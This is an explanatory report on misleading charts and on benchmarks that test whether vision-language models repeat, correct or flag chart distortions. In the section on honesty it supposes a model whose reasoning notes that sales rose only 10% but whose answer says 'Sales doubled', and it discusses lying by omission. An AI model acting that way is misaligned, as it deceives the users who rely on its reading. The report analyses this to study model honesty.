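# Do Vision-Language Models Notice, Correct or Repeat Misleading Charts?

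## How accurate data can produce a misleading chart

A chart uses the position, size or colour of marks to represent numbers. A misleading chart leads readers to a conclusion that those numbers do not support, even though every value in it may be correct. The standard example is a bar chart whose vertical axis starts just below the smallest value, so that a small difference between two values takes up nearly the full height of the chart. Writers on statistics have collected misleading charts since at least the 1950s, when Darrell Huff published *How to Lie with Statistics*. Researchers now call the feature that misleads readers a misleader, whether it is in the drawing or in the text around it.

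Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, now process these charts too. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, point out that lay users are turning to such models for help with charts they find online, and that a user may trust a flawed chart if the model misses the flaw. Researchers first studied how misleading charts affect people, and much of the research on models borrows its charts, categories and tests from that earlier work.

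### How charts encode numbers

Charts represent numbers with visible properties. A dot plot uses position along an axis, a pie chart uses angle, a bubble chart uses area, and a shaded map uses the lightness or saturation of a colour. People read some of these properties more accurately than others. In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) proposed an order from most to least accurate: position along a common scale; position along scales that do not line up; length, direction and angle; area; volume and curvature; shading and colour saturation. They left out hue because red, green and blue have no single natural order from small to large.

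In one experiment, 51 people judged 50 bar charts. Dots marked two bars, or two segments of stacked bars, and participants said which was smaller and estimated at a glance what percentage it was of the larger. When the marked bars or segments started from the same baseline, participants could compare the positions of their tops. When the marked segments were higher up in a stack, participants could compare only their lengths, and average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. A second experiment compared bar charts with pie charts of the same numbers. Judging angles in the pie charts produced errors about twice as large as judging positions in the bar charts.

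Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the first experiment with about 50 online workers for each chart and again found position well ahead of length. They also tested pie slices (angle) and bubbles (area) in the same format. Both did worse than position, and bubbles did worse than slices. Angle did no worse than length, although theory had suggested that it should. *An experiment in graphical perception*, which compared six kinds of judgement, did place angle below length. Position came first and area came last in each of these comparisons, but the order in between is less settled.

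People also tend to underestimate differences in area. A law of psychophysics relates perceived magnitude p to actual magnitude a by p = k × a^α, where the exponent α depends on the property being judged. The exponent is close to 1 for length. *Misinformed by Visualization* (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives about 0.7 for area, so a bubble with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large. The exponent also varies between people and with the instructions they receive, so a designer cannot simply correct for it.

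Bars are a special case because they show a value through both the position of the bar's top against the axis and the bar's length from the baseline. Cleveland and McGill conjectured that readers rely mostly on position, and partly on length and area. If the axis doesn't start at zero, the top of each bar still lines up with the right number, but the lengths are no longer proportional to the values.

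### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983), proposed a measure of this kind of distortion, which he called the lie factor:

lie factor = relative change in the drawing ÷ relative change in the data

A lie factor of 1 means the drawing is in proportion to the data. Anything above 1 exaggerates the change, and anything between 0 and 1 understates it.

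If a company's sales rise from 50 one year to 55 the next, they have grown by 10%. On a bar chart whose axis starts at 45, the first bar is 5 units high and the second is 10, so the rise looks like 100%. Dividing the apparent rise of 100% by the actual rise of 10% gives a lie factor of 10. Both values are accurate, and a reader who checks the axis labels can recover them.

For two bars on a truncated axis, the lie factor simplifies to a ÷ (a − b), where a is the first value and b is where the axis starts. The second value drops out, so the distortion depends only on the fraction of the first bar that is cut off. Moderate truncation causes moderate distortion, but the distortion grows very fast as the start of the axis approaches the first value. If the first value is 50, the lie factor is 2 when the axis starts at 25, 10 when it starts at 45, and 50 when it starts at 49.

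Broadcast examples reach the upper part of that range. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News bar chart of a tax rate in which the second bar is six times as tall as the first, although the second rate is only 1.13 times the first. By Tufte's formula, the chart has a lie factor of about 38.

Lo and colleagues note that the measure doesn't detect an upside-down axis and wrongly flags some legitimate designs, such as a logarithmic scale or a flat map of the Earth. It also works only if percentage changes in the data are meaningful. Correll and colleagues show a misleading chart, tweeted by the magazine *National Review*, that flattens a century of global warming by starting the temperature axis at zero degrees Fahrenheit. Zero Fahrenheit is an arbitrary point, so the "relative change" in the measure's denominator would be different in Celsius.

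### The main misleaders

Truncating an axis exaggerates a real difference, while inverting it can reverse the difference. *Deceptive Visualization* treats exaggeration and reversal of the message as two separate classes of deception. The best-known reversal is a Reuters graph of gun deaths in Florida, which Bergstrom uses as a teaching case in *Calling Bullshit*. The graph puts zero at the top of the vertical axis, so firearm murders seem to plunge after the state adopted its "Stand Your Ground" law in 2005, when in fact they rose. The example is more famous than typical, since 11 of the 19 inverted axes that Lo and colleagues found in a large collection of criticised charts were copies of this one graph.

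A dual-axis chart plots two series in one frame, each with its own scale, one on the left and one on the right. Designers often use it because a series in the hundreds would look flat on the same scale as a series in the millions. But the designer sets each scale independently, and those choices determine where the lines cross and how closely they appear to move together. A reader who reads both lines against the same axis will also get the values of one of them wrong.

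A chart's aspect ratio, the proportion of its width to its height, affects how steep a line looks. The same line looks steep in a tall, narrow frame and gentle in a wide, low one. Stretching a chart upwards multiplies every height by the same amount, so the ratios between heights stay the same and the lie factor does not change. Readers still respond to the steeper slope. Correll and colleagues cite work by Charles Berger (2005) in which people found steeper lines more threatening.

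Three-dimensional effects use perspective, which makes near objects larger, so a slice at the front of a tilted pie covers more of the page than an equal slice at the back. Bubbles and pictograms exaggerate differences when the designer scales the radius, rather than the area, to the value. If the values 50 and 55 set the radii of two circles, the second circle has 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the area of the first. The drawing shows a rise of 21% where the data rise by 10%, a lie factor of 2.1. People's underestimation of area partly offsets this exaggeration. If perceived area grows as actual area to the power of 0.7, the difference would look like about 14%, compared with about 7% if the designer had scaled the areas correctly.

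Uneven tick values are easy to overlook because the axis looks regular. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ticks labelled 10, 20, 40 and 45 at equal distances. A step of 20 then takes up the same space as a step of 5, so a steady rise looks curved. Uneven bins have a similar effect in charts that group people by age or income, where a wider bin includes more people and looks more important.

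A chart type can imply something that is not true of the data. A pie chart implies that its slices add up to a whole, which is false if the slices are answers to a question that allowed several choices. A line implies continuity between its points, which makes no sense if the points are countries. Colours can mislead in the same way. Lo and colleagues describe a map that divides a continuous percentage into differently coloured classes, so that a region at 46.11% is red and its neighbour at 46.12% is blue. Other charts are not drawn to scale, so the sizes of their bars or slices do not match the printed labels. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues call this misrepresentation, and it is the most frequent misleader in Misviz, their collection of 2,604 real charts. It affects 32% of them, compared with 14% for 3D effects and 9% for truncated axes.

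### Design violations and reasoning errors

Every misleader described so far is a design violation, a fault in how someone drew the data. A chart can also mislead when it is drawn correctly. Suppose the company's sales over three years were 70, 50 and 55, and a press release shows only the last two on an axis starting at zero, under the title "Sales are growing". The bars are in proportion and the title is true of them. The error is in leaving out the first year and in the conclusion the title suggests. Errors in how someone selects data or in what they claim from them are called reasoning errors.

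Lo and colleagues built a taxonomy of chart faults. They collected 129,125 images from searches for terms such as "misleading chart" and from a Reddit forum devoted to ugly data graphics, then examined 6,500 of them, stopping when new images no longer revealed new faults. Of 1,979 relevant charts, 1,143 had at least one fault. They sorted the faults into 74 types across five stages: choosing the data, designing the chart, plotting it, perceiving it and interpreting it. Cherry-picked data belong to the first stage and false causal claims to the last, with the classic axis tricks in between. Not all 74 types mislead. A missing title or illegible text confuses readers but doesn't give them a false belief. *I Came Across a Junk* (2024) lists 76 flaws and classes only 38 of them as misinformation.

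A chart can contain a misleader even if its designer did not intend to mislead. Lo and colleagues found that some designers had inherited uneven age groups from their data source, and others had added visual cues to prevent a misreading that happened anyway. O'Brien, who studied deceptive charts paired with explanatory text, counts unintentional use of a deceptive technique as an ethical transgression.

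How often bad design is the problem depends on which charts are sampled. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19, not selected for having been criticised. Only about 12% of the posts contained a design violation, and the share was practically the same in neutral posts and in posts that argued for an opinion. Of the 1,539 opinion posts, 1,291 (84%) contained a reasoning error. The most common errors were causal claims that the chart could not support and cherry-picked data, such as a comparison of infections in the summers of 2020 and 2021 that left out the sharp fall in between. Only 10 posts in the whole set contained a misreading of the chart's values.

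Lisnic and colleagues conclude that research pays too much attention to design violations relative to their part in spreading misinformation. By their count, 57% of the charts in Lo's collection had faults of design or perception, and only 7% were faithful plots with a misleading message. But that collection consists of charts that people had already reported as misleading, and people report what they can spot. The Twitter figures may also miss deceptive charts, as Lisnic and colleagues acknowledge, because they could call a chart misleading only if the text of the post showed faulty reasoning. If a truncated axis misled a reader who didn't post about it, they could not detect that. They had good reason to rely on the text. Whether a chart is misleading is partly a matter of judgement, even for trained annotators, and when four annotators rated 400 posts directly for deceptiveness, their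 agreement was very low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.67 is the usual minimum).

### What misleading charts do to readers

Some experiments show people a clean chart and a misleading chart of the same data, so any difference in the answers must come from the drawing. Pandey and colleagues (2015) used single pairs of such charts and found that people rated the difference between bars as greater when the axis did not begin at zero. Lauer and O'Brien (2020) built four pairs, whose misleading versions were a bar chart and a line chart with truncated axes, a bubble chart not drawn to scale, and a pie chart with a 3D effect. Readers rated the size of an effect on a scale from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). No rating is correct, but both charts in a pair should receive the same one, and readers' ratings changed with the drawing.

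Other tests ask questions that do have a correct answer. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, summarise human results on two of them:

| Test | Charts and questions | Correct on sound charts | Correct on misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 15 sound and 45 misleading charts, multiple choice | 80% | 39% |
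| CHARTOM | 56 questions, each with a clean and a misleading chart | 89% | 49% |

Accuracy is about 40 percentage points lower on misleading charts in both CHARTOM and CALVI. The CHARTOM figure is more reliable because each question appears with both a sound and a misleading version of the chart. In CALVI, the sound and misleading charts are different items, so some of the gap could reflect harder questions. Both tests use invented data, so readers cannot answer from general knowledge, which would help protect them from misleading charts in daily life.

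The averages combine very different results for different misleaders. Readers answered 91.5% of questions correctly where area encoded the values, but 16.1% where the chart had a dual axis. An overall score for "misleading charts" therefore depends heavily on the mix of misleaders in the test, which matters when comparing scores.

Expertise offers limited protection against truncated bar graphs. In *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) found that doctoral students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were susceptible to them. The quantitative students were slightly less susceptible when nobody had warned them about truncated axes. However, Lisnic and colleagues cite a study in which distorted axes had a limited effect that varied with context, especially among readers with higher data literacy.

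Experiments by Correll and colleagues come closest to explaining why knowing about truncated axes protects readers so little. In the first, 40 online participants looked at charts of two or three values on axes starting at 0, 25 or 50%, and rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they changed. Moving the start of the axis from 0 to 25% raised the average rating by 0.36 points, even though 78% of the participants correctly answered a separate test question about truncated axes. In the second experiment, the researchers marked the truncation with a break in the bars and the axis or with a gradient that faded out the bottom of each bar. Neither marking significantly reduced the ratings.

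In the third experiment, 25 participants had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating. Their estimates of the change between the bars were no worse on the more heavily truncated charts, but they still rated the change as more severe. In effect, they read 50 and 55 and reported an impression closer to a doubling. A reader can therefore read the numbers correctly and still get an exaggerated impression, which a test of the values alone would miss.

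### When truncation misleads

Practitioners disagree about which charts need an axis that starts at zero, and they disagree most about line charts. Huff wanted every chart of positive values to start at zero, including line charts. Alberto Cairo, who wrote *How Charts Lie*, asks for a zero baseline when height or length represents the value, but is less strict about line charts, which use position and angle. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue similarly from a principle of proportional ink, which requires a bar's inked area to be proportional to the quantity it represents. A line has no such area. Tufte advises choosing a baseline for a time series that shows the data, not the zero point. Chad Skelton takes a middle position and would start most line charts at zero, unless zero is arbitrary or starting there would hide a small but important change.

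A zero baseline makes no sense for some kinds of chart. A 1% change in a share price can mean a large gain or loss, but it would be hard to see on an axis that starts at zero. A chart of climate anomalies shows departures from a long-term average, so that average is the natural reference point.

Correll and colleagues tested the assumption behind the exemption for line charts, which is that truncation misleads by distorting the proportions of bars. If that were right, truncation should inflate ratings more for bar charts than for line charts, but the two produced nearly the same ratings at every level of truncation (p = 0.50 for the difference). The samples were small and the charts had no real subject matter, so the study may have missed a modest difference, but the results don't support treating truncated line charts as harmless.

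The authors argue that no independent standard exists for how large a difference ought to look, and that any choice of axis gives it some apparent size. They therefore do not draw the obvious inference that Huff was right. They advise designers to ask which differences matter in their subject and to choose a range that makes those differences visible. They also reject strictly dividing charts into honest and dishonest.

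A chart can be judged misleading by two standards. Under the first, a chart misleads when it breaks its own encoding rules, as when a bar's length is out of proportion to its value. This standard is strict and easy to apply. Under the second, a chart misleads when it gives readers a wrong idea of how much something matters. Applying this standard requires knowing what the numbers are about, because a rise from 50 to 55 is trivial in some settings and an emergency in others. Truncated bar charts fail the first standard and usually the second, while truncated line charts pass the first but may fail the second. Two of Lo's coders, sorting charts by hand, had to call in a third author to decide whether truncation was valid in some line charts. Scoring a model on whether it calls such a chart misleading therefore requires choosing between the two standards.

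### What a vision-language model is

A typical VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing at each step which token is likely to come next. A truncated bar chart therefore gives the model two kinds of evidence, the heights of the bars and the printed axis labels. Developers train VLMs in stages. In pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the encoder learns from captioned images, though some developers train on text and images together from the start. In instruction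 tuning, the model learns from examples of questions and good answers, often including questions about charts. In preference training, human raters compare alternative answers, or a reward model trained on such comparisons scores them, and the developer adjusts the VLM towards answers that were rated or scored higher. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or reading a value off a chart.

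## What counts as noticing, correcting or repeating a distortion

Suppose a user uploads the earlier bar chart of company sales, with bars at 50 and 55 on an axis that starts at 45, and asks a VLM, "What does this chart show?" This is a neutral prompt, because it doesn't hint that the chart may mislead. The model's answer can be right or wrong in several ways, and scoring it only as correct or incorrect hides some of the differences.

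### Six possible answers

| What the model does | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the impression | "Sales doubled." | Inaccurate |
| Gives the true values but keeps the misleading emphasis | "Sales surged from 50 to 55." | Accurate but misleading |
| Corrects silently | "Sales rose by 10%, from 50 to 55." | Honest |
| Corrects and flags | "Sales rose by 10%, from 50 to 55. The axis starts at 45, so the rise looks much larger than it is." | Honest |
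| Flags but still concludes wrongly | "The axis doesn't start at zero, so be careful, but sales roughly doubled." | Accurate warning, inaccurate conclusion |
| Flags a fault that is not there | "Sales rose by 10%, but the chart misleads because its axis is upside down." | Accurate conclusion, inaccurate warning |

Repeating means giving the user the false impression that the misleader creates. "Sales doubled", "surged from 50 to 55" and the warning followed by "roughly doubled" all do this. Correcting means giving the reading that the data support, with or without a warning. Flagging means telling the user about the misleader. A false alarm means naming a misleader that is not there, or calling a sound chart misleading. In the upside-down example, the model's overall verdict is still right because the chart does mislead, so a test that recorded only the verdict would give the model credit.

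Noticing means registering the misleader, and this has to show in the model's output, either in the answer or in the reasoning text that many models write before it. An accurate flag is evidence of noticing. A silent correction is not, because a model can read 50 and 55 from the printed labels and calculate the 10% difference without registering where the axis starts. A model can also mention the axis in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer.

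### Misleading with true statements

The numbers in "Sales surged from 50 to 55" are correct, but the sentence misleads by implying something it doesn't state. The philosopher Paul Grice called this implicature in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperative, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and staying relevant. Someone who hears "surged" therefore assumes the speaker had a reason to choose a strong word, and infers that the rise was large.

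An even clearer case is "The second bar is twice as tall as the first." This is true of the drawing, but a listener will probably infer that sales doubled. That inference passes one of Grice's tests for an implicature, because the speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction by adding "but sales rose by only 10%". "Surged" is less clear-cut because a large increase is part of what the word means. But the word has no numerical threshold, and in some industries a 10% rise in a year is a surge. The word repeats the distortion only if the model chose it because of the bars' heights. If the model would have used the same word for a clean chart of the same data, the truncated axis is not the cause.

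Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) distinguishes lying from misleading by what the speaker says. Roughly, a liar says something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth. A person who deliberately misleads tries to create a false belief without saying anything they believe to be false. Saul argues that misleading is not, in general, morally better than lying. If she is right, there is little reason to treat "surged from 50 to 55" more leniently than "doubled" for the same rise when the speaker knows how small it was.

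But both lying and deliberate misleading depend on the speaker's state of mind. A model that answers "Sales doubled" without having registered the truncated axis is mistaken rather than dishonest. Correll and colleagues' readers weren't dishonest when truncated axes swayed them, even though most of them knew about the trick. Similarly, if a model identifies the truncation when a user asks about it afterwards, this doesn't prove that it had registered the truncation when it first answered, because the question may have prompted it to look.

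It is reasonable to call a model dishonest when its reasoning text records that the axis starts at 45 and that sales rose by 10%, but its answer is "Sales doubled." Even then, the charge assumes that the reasoning text reflects how the model reached its answer and that words such as "belief" and "intention" apply to models, which philosophers dispute. The user ends up with the same false belief whether the model misread the chart or noticed the distortion and left it out of the answer, but the first problem calls for better chart reading and the second for reporting what the model noticed.

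### When a warning is due

Whether a misleader matters depends on the question as well as the chart, so some correct answers need no warning. The truncated axis doesn't affect the answer to "What were sales in the second year?", which is 55, or to "Did sales rise?" An inverted axis would affect the answer to the second question, and a dual axis can distort even the reading of a single value.

These categories are harder to apply when the user is blind. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists making charts accessible to people with visual impairments among the uses of VLMs. A blind user who asks for a description is asking about the chart as well as the data, so "Sales rose by 10%, from 50 to 55" is accurate but incomplete. The sight of the bars can't mislead them, but a description that says the second bar is twice as tall and omits the axis range can mislead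 them in the same way. A good description gives the values, the relative heights and the start of the axis, so that the user also knows what sighted colleagues will see in the same chart.

A user may also ask what the chart's author is claiming. "The chart suggests that sales soared" is then a correct answer, because it attributes the impression to the chart without endorsing it. A scorer who searched answers for words like "soared" would wrongly count it as repeating the distortion. Blasilli and Angelini allow for this difference by asking a model both to interpret what a chart conveys and to draw its own conclusion. If the user seems likely to rely on the author's claim, the model should add that the rise was 10%.

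A truncated axis is sometimes the right design, as in a line chart of global temperature. Stating the axis range is harmless, but a model that calls the chart misleading because the axis doesn't start at zero has raised a false alarm.

These cases leave open what a model should do by default, and there are arguments for two different rules. One is to flag every misleader. A model rarely knows what a user will do with an answer. Someone who asks only whether sales rose may later paste the chart into a presentation without having been told about the axis. If the model doesn't mention a misleader, users also cannot tell whether it decided the problem didn't matter or missed it. Giving the right numbers may not be enough, since knowing the values did not protect Correll and colleagues' readers.

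The main argument against this rule is that it could produce too many unnecessary warnings. Users who see a warning on most charts may stop reading the warnings. Many would also be wrong unless the model was very accurate. If about 12% of charts contained a design violation, as in the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic and colleagues studied, a model that caught every violation but also flagged a tenth of the remaining charts would be wrong in about 42% of its warnings. It is also unclear whether warnings work, since marking the truncation on the chart made no significant difference to readers in Correll and colleagues' study. But those readers received no explanation in words, so a sentence from a model might work better.

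The other rule is to flag only what would change the user's conclusion. Grice's account of relevance supports this rule, because an irrelevant warning can mislead. If a user asks whether sales rose and the model answers "Yes, but the axis is truncated", the "but" suggests that the rise is in doubt. The rule's weakness is that the model has to predict which conclusion the user will draw, and if the prediction is wrong, the user won't know that a relevant warning was left out.

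The narrower rule is better if the model interprets it broadly. Truncation should count as relevant to open questions, such as "What does this chart show?", and to questions about the size of a difference, because the user will probably keep looking at the chart. One sentence giving the actual change and explaining why it looks larger adds little length to the answer. If the user asks for a single value or a yes or no, the model can omit the warning unless the user's purpose makes it relevant.

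### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, comes close to the narrower rule. Under the heading "Do not lie", it prohibits intentionally untrue statements and "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It calls the latter "lying by omission", a broader use of "lying" than Saul's. A model that notices the truncated axis and lets the user believe that sales doubled would break this rule. A model that never noticed the truncation would not be withholding anything deliberately, so its mistake would fall under a separate instruction to avoid errors of fact and reasoning.

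One of the document's examples treats an accurate answer as misleading. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model gives only the distance in kilometres, because the reply doesn't mention the conflict with the user's request. The document also lists "selective emphasis" among the ways a model might steer a user, but the rule applies only when the model is pursuing its own agenda. A model that wrote "surged from 50 to 55" would not break the rule if it had taken that emphasis from how the chart was drawn.

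OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but below no answer. By that ranking, if sales did not double, "be careful, but sales roughly doubled" is slightly better than "Sales doubled", and both are worse than declining to answer. OpenAI also tells models to assume that users want to learn and find the truth, and says models should correct factual inaccuracies gently, without becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

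The closest parallel to a request for one value is a pair of examples about code. In both, the task is to add type labels to a function that is meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that starts its search at zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. If the output goes straight into another program, the model should make only the requested change. In a chat, it should make the same change and then mention the possible bug. By analogy, a program that requests the values behind a chart should get only those values, while a person in a chat could also get a sentence about the axis. The analogy is imperfect because the bug makes the function return wrong results, whereas the truncated axis leaves the values correct.

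None of these provisions mentions charts. Two of the examples involve images (a blurry pill bottle and a printed page obscured by glare), and in both the model should tell the user that it can't read the text. A misleading chart is a different problem because it is usually legible.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully follow it. The Model Spec therefore provides a standard for judging answers about charts, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI's models answer. In the Model Spec, truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so a user's casual tone would not permit a model to omit an important warning.

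### What a test can observe

The most direct test of whether a model repeats a distortion is to compare its answers about a clean chart and a misleading chart of the same data. Mahbub and colleagues built 800 such pairs, 100 for each of eight misleaders. They asked the same neutral question about both charts in a pair, adapting questions that Lauer and O'Brien had written for human readers. The model chose one of seven options to rate, for example, how large a difference was, and justified its choice. The researchers counted the model as misled if its choice changed, and measured the effect as the absolute difference between the two ratings.

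A changed answer shows that the drawing influenced the model, but not always that the model repeated the distortion. A model that overcorrected for the truncated axis and rated the difference as smaller than on the clean chart would also count as misled. An unchanged answer is ambiguous. Two small open models, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternLM-7B, showed no significant shift on truncated bar charts, while all five proprietary models did. The test gives the statistic reported for both small models (z = −1.00, p = 0.32) when only one pair out of 100 differs. These models may have read the labels correctly each time or given much the same answer whatever the chart showed.

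A test of whether a model corrects a distortion needs questions with a known right answer, and the misleader must suggest a different answer. For the truncated chart, the test could ask "By what percentage did sales rise?" but not "Did sales rise?", because truncation exaggerates the size of the rise without changing its direction. A description such as "surged from 50 to 55" would pass a check of the numbers alone, even though "surged" exaggerates the change. To catch misleading emphasis, researchers could compare the model's descriptions of the clean and misleading charts, or give people only the descriptions and ask how large they think the change was.

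The best evidence that a model has noticed a distortion is that it names the right misleader. Blasilli and Angelini call one of their test conditions "spontaneous", but they tell the model in the prompt that the chart "may or may not be misleading" and ask for a verdict, so the condition tests whether a model notices a misleader when asked to consider one. The model's reasons also need checking against the chart, because Blasilli and Angelini found that models' explanations of why a chart seemed misleading were similar in meaning whether or not the chart was misleading.

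The same set of results can also include both noticing and repeating. In the test by Mahbub and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the inverted axis in 79% of 100 cases, but its ratings of those charts shifted significantly overall. The cases it missed may account for the shift.

Flagging a distortion unprompted is the hardest behaviour to test. The test needs a neutral question, an answer in the model's own words, and some undistorted charts to reveal false alarms. A multiple-choice test cannot show this behaviour, because a model that picks "10%" has no way to add that the axis starts at 45. Mahbub and colleagues asked for a justification, which gives the model room to mention the axis. But unlike a user's ordinary question, it also prompts the model to explain its reading.

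## Whether models repeat the distorted impression

A model that reports doubled sales may have relied on the heights of the bars, or it may read bar charts badly in general. Asking the same neutral question about a clean and a misleading chart of the same data helps separate these explanations. If the model answers correctly only on the clean chart, poor chart reading cannot fully explain the error. The first large comparison of models had few such pairs and mostly used different charts and questions for the two conditions.

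### Accuracy close to guessing

Tonglet and colleagues first posted their results in 2025. They tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024, so their main scores are now mostly of historical interest. They asked the models 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about sound ones. The misleading charts came from CALVI, CHARTOM and Lo's collection of real charts. The researchers wrote 42 new multiple-choice questions for the charts from Lo's collection.

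The models averaged 26.4% on the misleading charts, close to the 25.6% expected from random guessing. They were not guessing, however, because they scored 24 percentage points higher on the sound charts, and guessing would give about the same score on both. A few models did clearly worse than chance. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, answered 19.1% of the multiple-choice questions about misleading charts correctly, where guessing would have scored 31.3%, though it reached 56.2% on sound charts. A model can score that far below chance only if something draws it towards wrong options.

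CHARTOM gives the clearest comparison because its charts come in pairs, one clean and one misleading. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.3% on the clean charts to 23.2% on the misleading ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 62.5% to 37.5%. Fourteen of the 19 models lost more than 20 points. The other five scored below 40% even on the clean charts, so they had less accuracy to lose.

To find out what caused the errors, the researchers had three mid-sized open models write out their reasoning for 30 misleading charts. They traced 47 of the 58 wrong answers to the charts' misleading features and the other 11 to faulty arithmetic. The sample is small, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but a split this lopsided suggests that the charts did mislead these models.

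Models and people struggled with different misleaders, so experiments on people are a poor guide to which charts will mislead a model. The models' accuracy averaged 7.4% on charts that showed values as areas and 35.5% on charts with dual axes, while human readers found area easy and dual axes very hard. These averages are rough because the set had only five questions on area and eight on dual axes.

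Accuracy was higher on the real charts, at 34.7%, partly because the models could answer some questions from general knowledge. The researchers picked out 22 such questions, and GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. A correct answer about a famous chart may therefore come from memory, which would not help with new data such as last month's sales figures.

Newer models did better on both kinds of chart. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 55.9% on the misleading charts and 89.5% on the sound ones, compared with 39.9% and 71.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the original 19 models. The gap between the two kinds of chart hardly changed, at 34 points for GPT-5 and 32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of that gap may reflect harder questions about the misleading charts, since most of the misleading and sound charts were not paired with each other.

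The same researchers also had the 19 models rate Lauer and O'Brien's four pairs of charts. The models' ratings shifted significantly when the vertical axis was truncated, both for bars (p = 0.007) and for lines (p = 0.006). They did not shift significantly for bubbles drawn out of scale (p = 0.36) or for a 3D pie (p = 0.49). On average, the shifts were about as large as those of human readers. But there were only four pairs, two of them for truncated axes, so the results could reflect peculiarities of a few charts. Tonglet and colleagues call them preliminary for this reason.

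### Eight hundred pairs

In 2025, Mahbub and colleagues removed that limitation by using their 100 pairs for each of eight misleaders. They used a seven-point scale to test five proprietary models and five open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Inverted axes significantly shifted the answers of all ten models. A distorted aspect ratio shifted the answers of nine models, a truncated axis seven, and 3D pie charts only three. The answers of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each shifted on six of the eight misleaders, and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted on three.

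A significant result alone doesn't show how often a model changed its answer, but the test statistic, z, sets a minimum. In the signed-rank test that the researchers used, the square of z cannot exceed the number of pairs on which the answer changed. GPT-4o had a z of −7.78 for inverted axes, so it must have changed at least 61 of its 100 answers, most of them in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro coped best with inverted axes. Its z of −2.8 requires only eight changes, but its z of −5.6 on truncated bar charts means that it changed at least 32 answers there.

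The researchers compared each model's answer for the misleading chart only with its answer for the clean one. If a model chose option 4 for the clean chart and option 6 for the misleading one, they counted it as misled by two points, even if the data showed that option 6 was right.

### The Deception Score

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, dealt with this problem by giving every question a correct answer. Their new benchmark, VisDeception, again has 800 pairs across eight misleaders, but it merges two earlier categories of unsuitable chart types and adds maps with confusing colours. They took the data from ChartQA, a standard benchmark of ordinary chart questions, and used a script to calculate the correct option from the data table. In one pair, the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool FC differ by about 15%, so option 3 is correct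 for both the clean and the truncated chart.

The Deception Score is the average amount by which the misleading chart increases a model's error:

Deception Score = (1/N) × Σ ( |Mᵢ − Gᵢ| − |Oᵢ − Gᵢ| )

N is the number of pairs. For each pair i, G is the correct option, O is the model's answer for the original (clean) chart and M is its answer for the misleading chart. Suppose the correct option is 3 and the model chooses 4 on the clean chart and 6 on the misleading one. Its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. A score of zero means that, on average, the misleader added no error, and a negative score means that the model's answers were on average closer to correct on the misleading charts. The score can range from −6 to +6.

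The overall scores average eight equally large categories, and one category dominates them. The last column of this table averages the other seven:

| Model | Overall | Inverted axis | Other seven misleaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 2.57 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 2.19 | 0.17 |
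| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 2.43 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 2.61 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 2.09 | 0.43 |

Eight of the ten models scored an average of about 2 or more on inverted axes. In an example from the paper, a line shows a moderate increase (option 6), but Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the inverted version as a moderate decrease (option 2), an error of four points. Reversing a trend would add two points of error if the trend is slight, four if it is moderate and six if it is strong. An average of 2 is therefore consistent with a model reversing about half the trends if they are all moderate, or all of them if they are all slight.

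Much of the two Gemini models' advantage comes from one misleader, inverted axes. When charts with inverted axes are excluded, Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model, does as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking would change again with a different mix of misleaders.

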